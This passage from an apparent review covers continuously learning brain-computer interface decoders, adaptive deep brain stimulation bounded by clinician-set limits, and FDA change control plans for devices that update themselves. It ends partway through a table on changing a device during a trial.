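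Two groups working with people have had less success with alignment. Fan and colleagues tried the Factor Analysis Stabilizer, published by Degenhart and colleagues in 2020, on a handwriting interface and saw no apparent benefit. They suggest that handwriting may involve more complex patterns than moving a cursor, which would make it harder to align. Wilson and colleagues tested alignment methods on recordings spanning five years and found that small errors seemed to compound over time, whereas inferring the user's targets seemed to keep working. Both groups were promoting rival methods, so their comparisons may be somewhat biased against alignment. Still, Wilson and colleagues' result makes sense, because a device that aligns only the overall pattern cannot detect that it has matched "left" to "right", while a target on the screen would reveal the mistake.

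### Tests on recordings and in simulation

Several methods from 2025 look promising but have not yet faced a live user who reacts to the decoder.

In *EDAPT*, Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for scalp recordings on data from many people, then let the decoders adapt to each new person. They replayed nine existing sets of recordings one trial at a time. After each prediction, the decoder received the correct answer and retrained on the 50 most recent trials. Most updates took less than a fifth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

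The results below are for one of the four neural networks they tested, on one set of recordings for each task.

| Task | Fixed decoder | Alignment without labels | Learning from correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining a movement | 85% | 83% | 88% |
| Noticing a rare event | 87% | 83% | 92% |
| Looking at a flickering light | 95% | 95% | 96% |

Learning from correct answers raised accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points across all four networks on these three sets. Alignment alone was inconsistent and sometimes made a decoder worse. Decoders that started without data from other people did much worse still, with the network in the table falling to 32% accuracy on the flickering-light task. This suggests that a device should begin with a decoder that already works reasonably well and use continuous learning to personalise it.

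Haxel and colleagues say the most significant limitation of their method is the move from recordings to live use. The method also requires the correct answer after each trial, which is available when the user is following a computer's prompts but not when the user is acting freely.

Nallani and Shah (2025) simulated the closed loop in *Dual-Timescale Hebbian Accumulators for Online Spiking Neural Network Decoding*. Their decoder is a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do. It updates its weights at every time step and needs little memory, so it might eventually fit inside an implant. They connected it to 96 synthetic neurons that steered a cursor. After 150 reaches, they severely disrupted the signals, for example by silencing 90% of the neurons or changing the directions that 90% of them responded to.

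The learning decoder recovered to nearly its earlier speed within 15 to 20 reaches. Before the disruption, two neural network decoders with fixed weights also reached targets in less than 0.3 seconds, but afterwards they needed more than 1.5 seconds. On ordinary monkey recordings, however, the learning decoder was less accurate than a standard LSTM. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the real movements, compared with 0.79 for the LSTM. The learning rule also needs the correct velocity at every step, which a device for a paralysed person could only estimate.

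Zhou and Basu (2025) tried to manage with less information. Their decoder learns only whether its output was right or wrong. To find better answers, it sometimes has to try one that it does not currently think is best. If there are $C$ possible outputs and $\epsilon$ is the rate of experimentation, the probability of choosing output $c$ is

$$P(c) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[c = \text{best guess}] + \frac{\epsilon}{C}$$

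where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With four outputs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the decoder gives its best guess 92.5% of the time and deliberately tries something else the other 7.5%. This does no harm in Zhou and Basu's tests, which used monkey recordings and a simulated brain. In a robotic arm, some of these experiments would be movements that the user did not intend. The designers of such a device would have to confine them to situations where a wrong output does not matter.

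### Months and years of use in people

Early studies in people carried a cursor decoder over from one day to the next, and later work ran a speech interface at home for most of two years.

Silversmith and colleagues worked for about six months with their participant, who moved the cursor by imagining movements of his neck and right wrist. Without the daily resets, he could start using the decoder straight away while it kept adapting, according to the abstract that Inverse quotes. The researchers could also add new controls over time, because he kept his existing skills. This weakens the claim that a changing decoder prevents lasting skill, at least if the changes are gradual. But the study had only one participant, and it used surface electrodes with stable signals, which leave a decoder little drift to correct and so little need to change.

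Wilson and colleagues later used inferred targets to keep a cursor working for a person with electrodes inside the cortex, where recordings tend to change more. Their method outperformed alignment over one month of live use and two months of simulated use.

Fan and colleagues ran a longer test that included a direct comparison with a fixed decoder. Their participant was T5, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury whose cursor decoder Pun and colleagues also analysed. He attempted to write sentences by hand, and a neural network turned activity recorded by 192 electrodes into probabilities for each letter. A language model used these to build candidate sentences, and a larger one selected from them.

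The chosen sentence then became the training label. After every sentence, the device retrained the network on a mix of the new example and older data, so that the network would not forget what it had learned. It also added artificial noise to make the network less sensitive to drift. Retraining stopped once the network's error on its training data fell below a set level, because fitting the labels too closely would have taught it the language model's mistakes.

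T5 used the system about once a month for 403 days. In each of the 15 sessions, he wrote some sentences with the original decoder, whose weights were frozen, and some with a copy that recalibrated itself. Each session therefore tested both decoders on the same day's signals.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the self-recalibrating decoder | 93.84% |
| Wrong characters on the first day, before language-model correction | 3.22% |
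| Average wrong characters with self-recalibration, before language-model correction | 6.35% |
| Average writing speed | 73.2 characters a minute |

The frozen decoder's errors started rising on day 28 and then fluctuated, while the self-recalibrating decoder's stayed low. But the self-recalibrating decoder made more errors at the start of each session than it had in the previous one, and improved as T5 wrote. A user with something urgent to say first thing in the morning would therefore be using the decoder when it is least accurate.

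The study removed the calibration session but still relied on researchers to operate the system. T5, who could speak, told them when he had finished a sentence so that they could stop the decoder and start the recalibration by hand. He was also copying sentences from a standard collection of published English. The device never used the correct text for training, but language models handle this kind of sentence well. Private jokes, unusual names and half-finished thoughts would probably produce worse labels.

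T15's speech interface came closer to what supporters of continuous learning want. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported its first months of use. On the first day, 30 minutes of training data gave 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, another 1.4 hours of data gave 90.2% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Accuracy later settled at 97.5%.

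Card and colleagues then followed T15 at home. A decoder ran all day and recalibrated itself in the background. After each sentence, he could correct the text with his eyes or a brain-controlled cursor, and he then rated how accurate the decoded text had been. By about 22 months after surgery, he had used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. He talked with family and friends and kept a full-time job.

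| T15's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited the text | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

He rated strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, and often ran several sentences together, which lowered the scores. Even so, 7.7% is about 14,000 failed sentences. When he repeated sentences from a screen in periodic tests, accuracy exceeded 99%. The gap between those tests and daily life is a reason to be careful with accuracy figures from copying tasks, including T5's.

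In the home study, T15 also changed how he spoke in a way that engineers could not easily have planned for. He at first tried to speak aloud, then gradually switched to moving his face silently because it took less effort. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. Silent speech was less accurate in tests (96.5%, compared with more than 99% for speaking aloud), possibly because the brain activity differs. A fixed decoder gives a user a reason to stick with the old way of speaking even after finding a more comfortable one. A decoder that keeps learning can adapt to the change.

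It is difficult to say how much of T15's success came from continuous learning, because the researchers also fixed bugs, added features and eventually replaced the decoder with a more accurate design that needed little or no daily calibration. Ratings improved over the same period, but they alone cannot separate the effects of these changes. T15's care partners still spent about 20 minutes each day setting up the system, and he recalibrated the cursor decoder daily with a prompted exercise that took a few minutes or less.

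## The case for adapting stimulation only within limits set by a clinician

Patients with a deep brain stimulator often can't tell when the device has made a mistake. Supporters of limits therefore assume that some of the controller's errors will go unnoticed at first, and they want to restrict what it can do in the meantime. A clinician finds the weakest current that still controls the patient's symptoms and the strongest that the patient tolerates, and the device may only adjust the current between those two levels.

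Adapting stimulation within limits set by a clinician is close to current practice. *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* (Leung, Simpson and Thyagarajan, 2025) describes how a clinician tests each electrode contact by raising the current in steps of about 0.5 milliamps and noting where benefits and side effects begin. Most systems also let patients adjust the current themselves with a handset, up to a limit the clinician has chosen. In adaptive stimulation, an algorithm makes these adjustments.

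Clinician-set limits suit stimulators because much of the danger depends on a single number, the strength of the current. The designer of a robotic arm could similarly cap its speed or force. A speech decoder seems harder to limit this way because its mistakes don't come from an output being too large.

### From a brain rhythm to a change in current

*Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version of the rule. The system filtered the recording around the patient's strongest beta rhythm, smoothed the result into a running estimate of the rhythm's strength, and compared the estimate with a threshold. When the estimate crossed the threshold, the stimulator ramped up to an effective voltage over a quarter of a second.

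Medtronic's commercial system works in much the same way, with more safeguards. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, set out the steps:

1. The clinician picks a strong rhythm between 8 and 30 Hz, and the device measures the power in a band 5 Hz wide around it. (This is usually beta power, although the range starts a little lower.)
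2. The device averages the measurements, so that a momentary spike counts for little.
3. It compares the average with one or two thresholds.
4. If the signal crosses a threshold, the device waits for a set delay to check that the signal stays there.
5. It then changes the current at a set rate.
6. It stops at the upper or lower stimulation limit, whatever the signal does next.

The clinician can choose between two modes. The delays and rates below are those of ADAPT-PD, the trial behind the commercial system.

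| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High beta power | Current goes to the upper limit | Current rises gradually |
| Beta power between the thresholds | Does not arise | Current stays where it is |
| Low beta power | Current goes to the lower limit | Current falls gradually |
| Delay before a change | 0.2–0.5 seconds | 1.2–2 seconds |
| Default ramp time | 0.25 seconds | 2.5 minutes up, 5 minutes down |
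| Purpose | Cut short long bursts of beta activity | Follow the rise and fall of medication |

If $P$ is beta power and $A$ the current, the dual-threshold rule is

$$A_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases}\min(A+u,\;A_{\max}) & \text{if } P > \theta_{\text{high}}\\ A & \text{if } \theta_{\text{low}} \le P \le \theta_{\text{high}}\\ \max(A-d,\;A_{\min}) & \text{if } P < \theta_{\text{low}}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta_{\text{high}}$ and $\theta_{\text{low}}$ are the thresholds, $u$ and $d$ are small steps up and down, and $A_{\max}$ and $A_{\min}$ are the stimulation limits. The safety argument rests on the limits. $P$ can be complete nonsense and $A$ will still stay between $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$.

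The limits were narrow in the eight-patient study by Busch and colleagues. Among patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation and kept the same electrode contact, the lower and upper limits averaged 1.71 and 2.28 mA, compared with 2.04 mA when their stimulation was constant. A controller stuck at the upper limit would therefore deliver about 12% more current than constant stimulation, and one stuck at the lower limit about 16% less.

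A slow ramp gives some further protection. If the ramp time is the time taken to cross the whole range, a false signal lasting 30 seconds would raise the current by about 0.11 mA in dual-threshold mode. In single-threshold mode, the same signal would raise the current to the upper limit almost at once.

The lower limit is there because, as Stanslaski and colleagues explain, previous studies let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes came back.

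The software does little to ensure that the limits are sensible, so the protection depends on the clinician choosing them well. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), a clinician can set either limit from 0 to 25.5 mA. As a fallback, patients can pause the adaptive mode with their handset, which returns them to a constant level programmed by the clinician.

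### Setting the thresholds, and setting them again

Even within safe limits, the treatment works only if the thresholds match the patient's beta power, and matching them took Busch and colleagues a lot of effort. Patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits (between 4 and 13) before their settings were satisfactory or they gave up. One patient left before programming was complete because the extra visits seemed too much trouble for the likely benefit.

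At the first follow-up visit, stimulation was stuck at a limit in 6 of the 16 hemispheres (each patient has a lead on each side of the brain). In one patient, stimulation on the right side stayed at the upper limit for most of the day until the clinicians raised the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500, in the device's units. Another patient's thresholds, set from a short recording in the clinic, were too high for everyday life, so stimulation stayed at the lower limit while the patient still had symptoms.

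In three hemispheres, beta power also rose or fell over several days, so the clinicians had to keep changing the thresholds. Suppose a patient's beta power moves between 150 and 450 over a day, and the thresholds are 200 and 400. The current follows the patient's medication as intended. If the whole range then rises by 300 over a week, even the lowest reading is above 400, and the current stays at its upper limit. A clinician can fix this by raising both thresholds by 300, but when the trend reverses, every reading will be below them and the current will stay at its lower limit.

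The limits keep this failure mild, because an adaptive stimulator that gets stuck still delivers constant stimulation at only slightly the wrong strength. But the patient loses the benefit of adaptation until the next appointment, so in effect the clinician adjusts the device by hand every few weeks in place of its own learning.

Some researchers want to automate this. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease* describes an algorithm that forecasts changes in beta power over months, as a step towards stimulators that tune themselves. The recordings came from four patients, so it is early work. One patient preferred constant stimulation because it suppressed tremor better. This patient's tremor came back as the current approached the lower limit, so the clinicians had to keep the range small.

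The results were encouraging but modest for the patients in Busch's study who got through the programming. Their average well-being rose from 5.92 points on constant stimulation to 6.73 on adaptive stimulation, with a clear improvement in three patients. Dyskinesia didn't change on average, but it got significantly worse in two patients and better in one. Patients rated themselves at home and completed only about half of the questionnaires. They also knew which mode they were in, so six of the eight may have chosen to stay on adaptive stimulation partly because, after so many appointments, they hoped it was helping.

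### The trial behind the commercial system

The larger ADAPT-PD trial enrolled 68 people in its main group, all already doing well on constant stimulation. After a month of baseline measurements, clinicians spent up to two months adjusting the adaptive settings. Patients who found both modes acceptable then used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which. They could then continue with their preferred mode for about ten more months.

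The main measure was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, meaning the hours when symptoms were under control and involuntary movements weren't a problem. The trial would meet its goal if at least half of the patients lost less than two of these hours a day under adaptive stimulation. The results below come from *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), with further figures from Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*.

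| | Dual threshold (40 patients) | Single threshold (35 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who met the success criterion | 91% | 79% |
| Change in "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia | +1.3 hours a day | +0.6 hours a day |
| Change in time with poorly controlled symptoms | −1.6 hours a day | −0.7 hours a day |
| Patients with side effects from stimulation during the 30 days | 5 (12.5%) | 8 (22.9%) |

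None of these side effects was serious. Medtronic reports that 44 of the 45 patients who reached this stage chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

Several limitations weaken the 91% result. A patient could get somewhat worse and still meet the criterion, and the analysis of each mode left out anyone who had already found that mode unacceptable during the adjustment period. The researchers also changed the criterion after the fact. The FDA considers the new version stricter but notes that the change rules out a formal confirmatory test. Patients also knew when they had moved from constant to adaptive stimulation. Medtronic itself states that it cannot conclude that adaptive stimulation is superior.

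*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review, adds that the analysis excluded 33.8% of the people who enrolled, because their signal was inadequate or they did not tolerate the treatment. Anyone who went back to constant stimulation also left the study, which makes the long-term satisfaction figures look better. As the review interprets the results, adaptive stimulation beat constant stimulation in roughly 45% to 65% of patients, depending on the mode, and clinicians cannot reliably predict which patients those will be.

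The adjustment period matters more to the safety argument than the 30 days that followed it. During adjustment, 22.6% of patients had worsening Parkinson's symptoms and 24.5% had dyskinesia. Reprogramming resolved all the side effects except one case of insomnia. Over the whole trial, Medtronic attributes 155 adverse events to adaptive stimulation, 30% of the total. These figures support the claim that stimulation within well-chosen limits is fairly safe. They also show that clinicians find those limits partly by trial and error, which causes side effects in some patients.

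### A different signal, and a range that only goes down

A randomised trial much smaller than ADAPT-PD compared adaptive with constant stimulation without telling patients which they were getting. *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023) reported on three patients, and the final version, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024), added a fourth. Specialists had spent between 11 and 31 months optimising constant stimulation for the first three, so adaptive stimulation was compared with a well-tuned alternative. Those patients then alternated between the two at home in blocks of several days, spending about a month in total on each.

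The researchers searched a wide range of frequencies for the signal that best predicted each patient's symptoms. They chose a gamma rhythm at about 65 to 70 Hz, which was strong when patients were prone to dyskinesia, so the device lowers the current when the signal is high. According to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time patients spent with their most bothersome symptom, without worsening the opposite symptoms in the first three patients.

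In this study, beta power reliably tracked symptoms in only one of the five treated hemispheres among the first three patients while stimulation was on at home. This is some reason to worry about the commercial system, which depends on beta power, though five hemispheres are too few to be conclusive.

Gamma fades during sleep as well as when patients are stiff, so the device spent 96% of the night at the upper limit of stimulation. None of these patients reported unusual sensations during adaptive stimulation, but the upper limit for such a device has to be one that a person can tolerate all night, not just for an hour before the next dose of medication.

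A more cautious design puts the ceiling at the patient's usual current. Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation timed to gait phase improves walking*, worked with five people whose walking problems had persisted despite treatment or medication. The device detected when the opposite leg was swinging forward and varied the current between 50% and 100% of its usual strength within a single step. If it misjudged the step, the patient got too little current at that moment but never more than usual.

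The version of *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* published in 2026 reports that the device occasionally made errors in detecting steps, which made the periods of stronger stimulation too short or too long. The researchers recorded no adverse events.

Three of the patients compared settings at home without knowing which was active. When the current rose during the leg swing, the odds of reporting fewer falls were about four times as high as with constant stimulation. But the odds of reporting an improvement in rigidity were much lower, and one patient's freezing episodes became more frequent. A ceiling at the usual dose prevents stimulation above what the patient normally receives, but it doesn't prevent the harms of too little stimulation, and half the usual current is a large reduction.

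### How much error a patient can tolerate

*Adaptive DBS at Match Point* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) explains the reasoning behind limits most clearly. It discusses two tennis-playing patients whose recordings contained artefacts, one from the heartbeat and one from movement on court.

They argue that a controller can follow its program exactly and still deliver the wrong stimulation, because the brain signal it relies on is wrong. Better engineering will remove some of these errors but not all, since no brain signal accounts for all the variation in a patient's condition. Adaptive stimulation therefore needs what they call error tolerance. Developers should work out how much error is acceptable, and make sure patients are safe and comfortable when the current reaches one of its limits for no good reason.

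Some researchers distinguish errors that corrupt the signal constantly from those that occur only in certain situations, such as vigorous exercise. The second kind may be acceptable if it is brief. They compare this to tennis, where Jannik Sinner won about 90% of his matches in 2025 but only 56% of the points.

Sousa and Tinkhauser acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that nobody knows what margin of error is acceptable. They can't say how often adaptive stimulation must match the patient's condition for the patient to prefer it to constant stimulation, or why some people might tolerate errors better than others.

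The tennis comparison also makes the problem look easier than it is. A lost point does about the same damage whenever it comes, but the harm from a stimulation error depends on how long it lasts and what the patient is doing, so a single percentage can't define the margin. A device that is right 95% of the time is wrong for 48 minutes of a 16-hour day. Those errors might go unnoticed if they were spread over hundreds of ten-second episodes, but they could cause a fall if they came all at once while the patient was walking downstairs.

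Clinicians can at least test for tolerance more directly than the standard procedure does, by also trying the upper limit when the patient is on medication and the lower limit when the patient is off it. In ADAPT-PD, they first determined the upper limit off medication and the lower limit on medication, which are the conditions in which a correct controller would use each limit. A controller that makes an error could give the most current to a patient whose medication is already working, or the least to one whose medication has worn off.

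Busch and colleagues set the lower limit too low in four of eight patients because they had tested it on medication. They now recommend checking the lower limit while the patient is off medication in such cases. They also recommend checking the upper limit on medication if dyskinesia could create a false signal. If every patient could live comfortably at both limits, on and off medication, controller errors would matter much less.

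The drawback of these limits is that they narrow the range in which stimulation can adapt. The final ranges in Busch's study averaged only 0.58 mA, and as a range shrinks towards zero, adaptive stimulation becomes constant stimulation. Busch and colleagues suggest tightening the limits while the stimulation current doesn't match the patient's condition, then gradually restoring them once the controller is working properly.

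### Letting an algorithm learn inside the limits

All the devices so far follow fixed rules once a clinician has programmed them. Limits could also make it safer for a device to learn, by letting an algorithm search for better settings while barring it from dangerous ones.

Safe Bayesian optimisation is the most developed method for this. It builds a statistical model from the settings tried so far and uses it to predict how an untried setting $x$ would score for safety. The model gives a best guess, $\mu(x)$, and a measure of its uncertainty, $\sigma(x)$. The algorithm may try the setting only if

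$$\mu(x) - k\,\sigma(x) \ge h$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable score and $k$ sets how cautious to be. Suppose the lowest acceptable score is 6 and $k$ is 2. A setting with a predicted score of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 has a cautious estimate of 7, so the algorithm may try it. A setting with a predicted score of 7.5 and an uncertainty of 1.2 has a cautious estimate of 5.1 and is off limits for now. Trials of similar settings may later reduce the uncertainty enough to allow it.

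The search starts from settings that clinicians already consider safe and works outwards. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which developed the method for robots, allows several safety requirements at once, separate from the measure of performance. For a stimulator, these might be limits on scores for speech, dyskinesia and discomfort. The algorithm is guaranteed to stay safe only with high probability, and only if the model's assumptions are right.

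Researchers have tried this approach in people, including two experiments with spinal cord stimulation. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a search for stimulation settings that would help tetraplegic patients grip; bad settings can be painful. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), the researchers looked for stimulation settings that would activate particular muscles in one patient. They began with 132 trials of standard settings. The algorithm then proposed new ones, which the stimulator delivered for 800 milliseconds each. Muscle sensors measured the effect, and the patient and therapists scored each setting for safety. In addition to the algorithm's own limits, the researchers restricted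 the electrode combinations to those that made clinical sense.

*Meta-active Learning in Probabilistically-Safe Optimization* (2020) tested a related method for deep brain stimulation to treat seizures, using simulated brains built from rat data. Sarikhani and colleagues (2022), in the *Journal of Neural Engineering*, tested safe Bayesian optimisation in patients, including people with Parkinson's disease.

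Searching for safe settings is harder in Parkinson's disease than in the spinal experiments because the side effects of deep brain stimulation can take much longer to appear. A muscle responds to a pulse at once, and rigidity responds to deep brain stimulation within about 30 seconds, but Leung and colleagues note that dyskinesia usually appears a few hours after a change of settings. If each trial took three hours, 300 trials would need more than five weeks of testing around the clock. A faster algorithm would classify settings as safe before their side effects could appear.

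The basic method also assumes that a setting which was safe last month is still safe, but this may stop being true as the disease progresses or the medication changes. A clinician's limits can go out of date too, but they don't depend on the algorithm's model, so it makes sense to keep them as an outer boundary and recheck them from time to time.

Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, is further from the clinic and is still mostly limited to animals and simulations. Engineers could limit it by cutting off any current outside the permitted range, but it could still learn the wrong thing within that range. If the algorithm's only reward were low beta power, and more current always lowered beta power, its best strategy would be to stay at the upper limit all day. To avoid this, the reward would have to include a penalty for side effects, and the device would need a way to measure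 them, such as patient reports or a second signal like the gamma rhythm that Oehrn and colleagues used.

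## The case for approving a device's future changes in advance

Stimulation limits restrict what a device can do at any moment, but they don't settle who should check a new version of its algorithm before a patient depends on it. In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to significantly change a medical device normally files a new application and waits for the FDA's decision. A decoder that refits itself every night could require 365 applications a year.

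The FDA can instead review changes before they happen. The manufacturer describes what will change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong, and the FDA judges this plan together with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make any change that follows it without asking again. The safety argument is that a regulator doesn't need to see every new set of weights if it has already examined the procedure that produces and tests them.

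### From a discussion paper to the current guidance

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US statute on food, drugs and medical devices. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with an approved plan. The FDA can require the plan to include performance standards, labelling that supports safe use as the device changes, and a duty to notify if the device stops working as intended.

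The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. It issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current version also explains when a change still needs a new application. The FDA's own summary describes a plan with the same three parts as the 2024 text, which details what each should contain.

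The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining a model on new data of the same kind can qualify, but changing the device's intended use cannot.

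The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a change fails the test because of something in the plan itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change.

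The third part is an impact assessment. It compares the benefits and risks of each change, then describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the retrained software could also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new application to claim this ability, because the plan contained no tests for it. The same rule would probably apply to a speech decoder authorised for attempted speech if retraining also enabled it to detect imagined speech.

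### Automatic changes and changes for one patient

In the 2024 text, the FDA uses "continuous learning" to mean changes that software makes automatically. It is willing to consider plans for such changes, but warns that they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates can do, which applies the idea behind stimulation limits to the algorithm. It also encourages manufacturers to discuss a plan with FDA reviewers before applying, especially if the device is an implant.

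A plan can also allow devices to change differently across hospitals or patients. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions would justify a change and how often updates will happen, which can range from once a year or less to continuously.

In principle, then, a decoder that keeps adjusting to one person could qualify, but none of the guidance's six hypothetical examples involves a device that retrains itself on one person's data. In all six, the manufacturer makes and tests the change before releasing it. The closest example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition and updates it only at certain sites.

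In one version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer has to change the reference standard, meaning the method for deciding the right answer. It then needs a new application, even though the planned change is otherwise the same. This could matter a great deal for brain-computer interfaces, because their training labels always depend on an assumption about what the user intended. If a company's plan relied on prompted targets, it would probably have to go back to the FDA before switching to sentences corrected by a language model.

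Some of the FDA's usual expectations are also hard to meet with a decoder for one person. The agency wants test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. That makes sense for software that reads X-rays from thousands of patients, but recordings from other people show little about whether a decoder still works for its own user. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether stored data are enough to test a change, or whether someone needs to use the device. Changes to a brain-computer interface usually need testing with a user, because a decoder that predicts well on recordings may still give poor control.

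### A nightly refit written as a plan

The plan below is hypothetical. The FDA has not reviewed anything like it, and the numbers only show how the parts could fit together.

A hypothetical spelling device serves a person with paralysis, who attempts to write letters by hand. For each attempted letter, a linear decoder scores every possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. In the clinic, it gets 90% of letters right. Every night, the device refits the decoder to that day's recordings.

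| Part of the plan | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|
| Planned change | New weights, for this user only. The electrodes, the features, the type of decoder and the intended use stay the same |
| Permitted inputs | At least 5,000 letters from messages the user confirmed that day, excluding any recorded during an electrode fault or a known artefact. With fewer letters, the device keeps its current decoder |
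| Acceptance test | The device holds back 1,000 of these letters from training. The new decoder must get at least 88% of them right and score no more than 1 percentage point below the current decoder |
| Independent check | Once a week, the user copies a short text from the screen |
| Limit on change | The weights can move only a set distance in one night, and only a set distance in total from the decoder fitted in the clinic |
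| Rollback | The device stores the previous decoder and the clinic decoder. The user or a carer can restore either. The device restores the previous one itself if the user deletes far more letters than usual in the morning |
| Labelling | The instructions explain that the decoder may change overnight. The screen shows the date of the last change, and the user can turn updates off |

The limit on change could work as follows. Let $W_c$ be the weights of the clinic decoder, $W_t$ the weights in use today and $W_{t+1}$ tomorrow's. The plan requires

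$$\|W_{t+1}-W_t\| \le 0.1\,\|W_c\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|W_{t+1}-W_c\| \le 0.3\,\|W_c\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ measures the overall size of a table of weights. The first condition prevents a sudden jump, which could disrupt the user's skill. The second prevents a long series of small steps from carrying the decoder somewhere that nobody has tested. If every step goes in the same direction, the decoder reaches the outer limit after three nights, and a clinician has to check it before it can move any further.

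The acceptance test needs two conditions for the same reason. If each decoder only had to score within 1 point of the last, accuracy could fall by 30 points in a month without a failed test. The 88% floor prevents this if the labels are correct.

The amount of test data also matters. Suppose a bad refit produces a decoder whose true accuracy is 85%. In a test of only 100 letters, the decoder would pass with 88% or more by luck about a quarter of the time. If the device produced a decoder this bad every night, the chance of at least one passing within five nights would be about three in four. With 1,000 letters, the chance of a lucky pass on any one night falls below 1%. Collecting 5,000 letters would take a little over an hour at T5's handwriting speed of 73 characters a minute, but much longer on a slower device.

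Even a large test can give misleading results if its labels are wrong. When the user overlooks a mistaken letter and confirms the message, the mistake is recorded as the correct answer, and a decoder scores better for repeating it. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in the reference standard (here, the labels) tend to coincide with the device's own errors. The weekly copying task addresses this because its labels don't depend on the decoder, though it does bring back a little calibration work.

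Rollback is probably the easiest part to justify, given Ganguly and Carmena's evidence that learning a new decoder doesn't necessarily erase skill with the old one. But a user who communicates only through the decoder may be unable to select "restore" when the decoder fails, so the carer would need a separate button.

The FDA wants labelling to reflect the version in use, and a new version can require a new identification code. The FDA does not say in the 2024 text whether a nightly refit counts as a new version. If it does, one user's device could need hundreds of codes a year.

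To write the plan, the manufacturer has to decide in advance what counts as a bad update, which is valuable even if the FDA never sees the plan. But the manufacturer can't anticipate everything the user will do. A plan written around attempts to speak aloud, for example, might have blocked the updates T15 needed when he switched to silent speech.

### What the FDA asks of implanted interfaces

In 2021, the FDA published guidance for companies that want to test implanted interfaces in people with paralysis or amputations. It covers implants that restore movement or sensation, but not wearables or stimulators for Parkinson's disease. The FDA calls it "leapfrog" guidance, meaning early advice on a technology that is still developing.

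The FDA asks companies to describe their algorithms, including where the inputs come from and what the outputs control. Companies must verify and validate software again after changing it. If the software controls something like a wheelchair or prosthetic arm, their risk analysis should also cover hazards from algorithm updates. In a later note, the FDA adds that implanted interfaces should generally meet its "enhanced" level of software documentation.

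Testing each component separately can miss new risks that appear when the components work together. One company may make the electrodes, another the decoder and a third the robotic arm. The FDA therefore plans to evaluate the whole system. If a company can't test the whole system, it should explain why, and how it would trace a malfunction to the component responsible. This advice applies to learning devices too, because an update to the decoder could affect a robotic arm that hasn't changed.

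The FDA also wants companies to study these devices in people's homes, because laboratory studies may not show all the risks and benefits. It recommends following participants for at least a year, partly because implanted electrodes can lose their ability to detect signals. The long follow-up also helps in judging a learning decoder, since the signals might not drift much in a trial of only a few weeks.

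### Changing a device during a trial

For now, the rules on trials matter more than change control plans for many implanted interfaces, because a manufacturer gets a change control plan only as part of permission to market a device, and leading products haven't reached that stage. Neuralink, for example, received permission for a "pivotal" trial of its implant in people with ALS only in November 2026, as Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*.

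The US regulation *§ 812.35 Supplemental applications* (eCFR) gives companies three main ways to make a change during a trial.

| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A significant change to the device's design or basic principles of operation, or a protocol change that affects participants' safety | Get the FDA's approval first, and an ethics board's where appropriate |
| A smaller change to the device, made in response to what the company learned during the trial | Notify the FDA within five working days |
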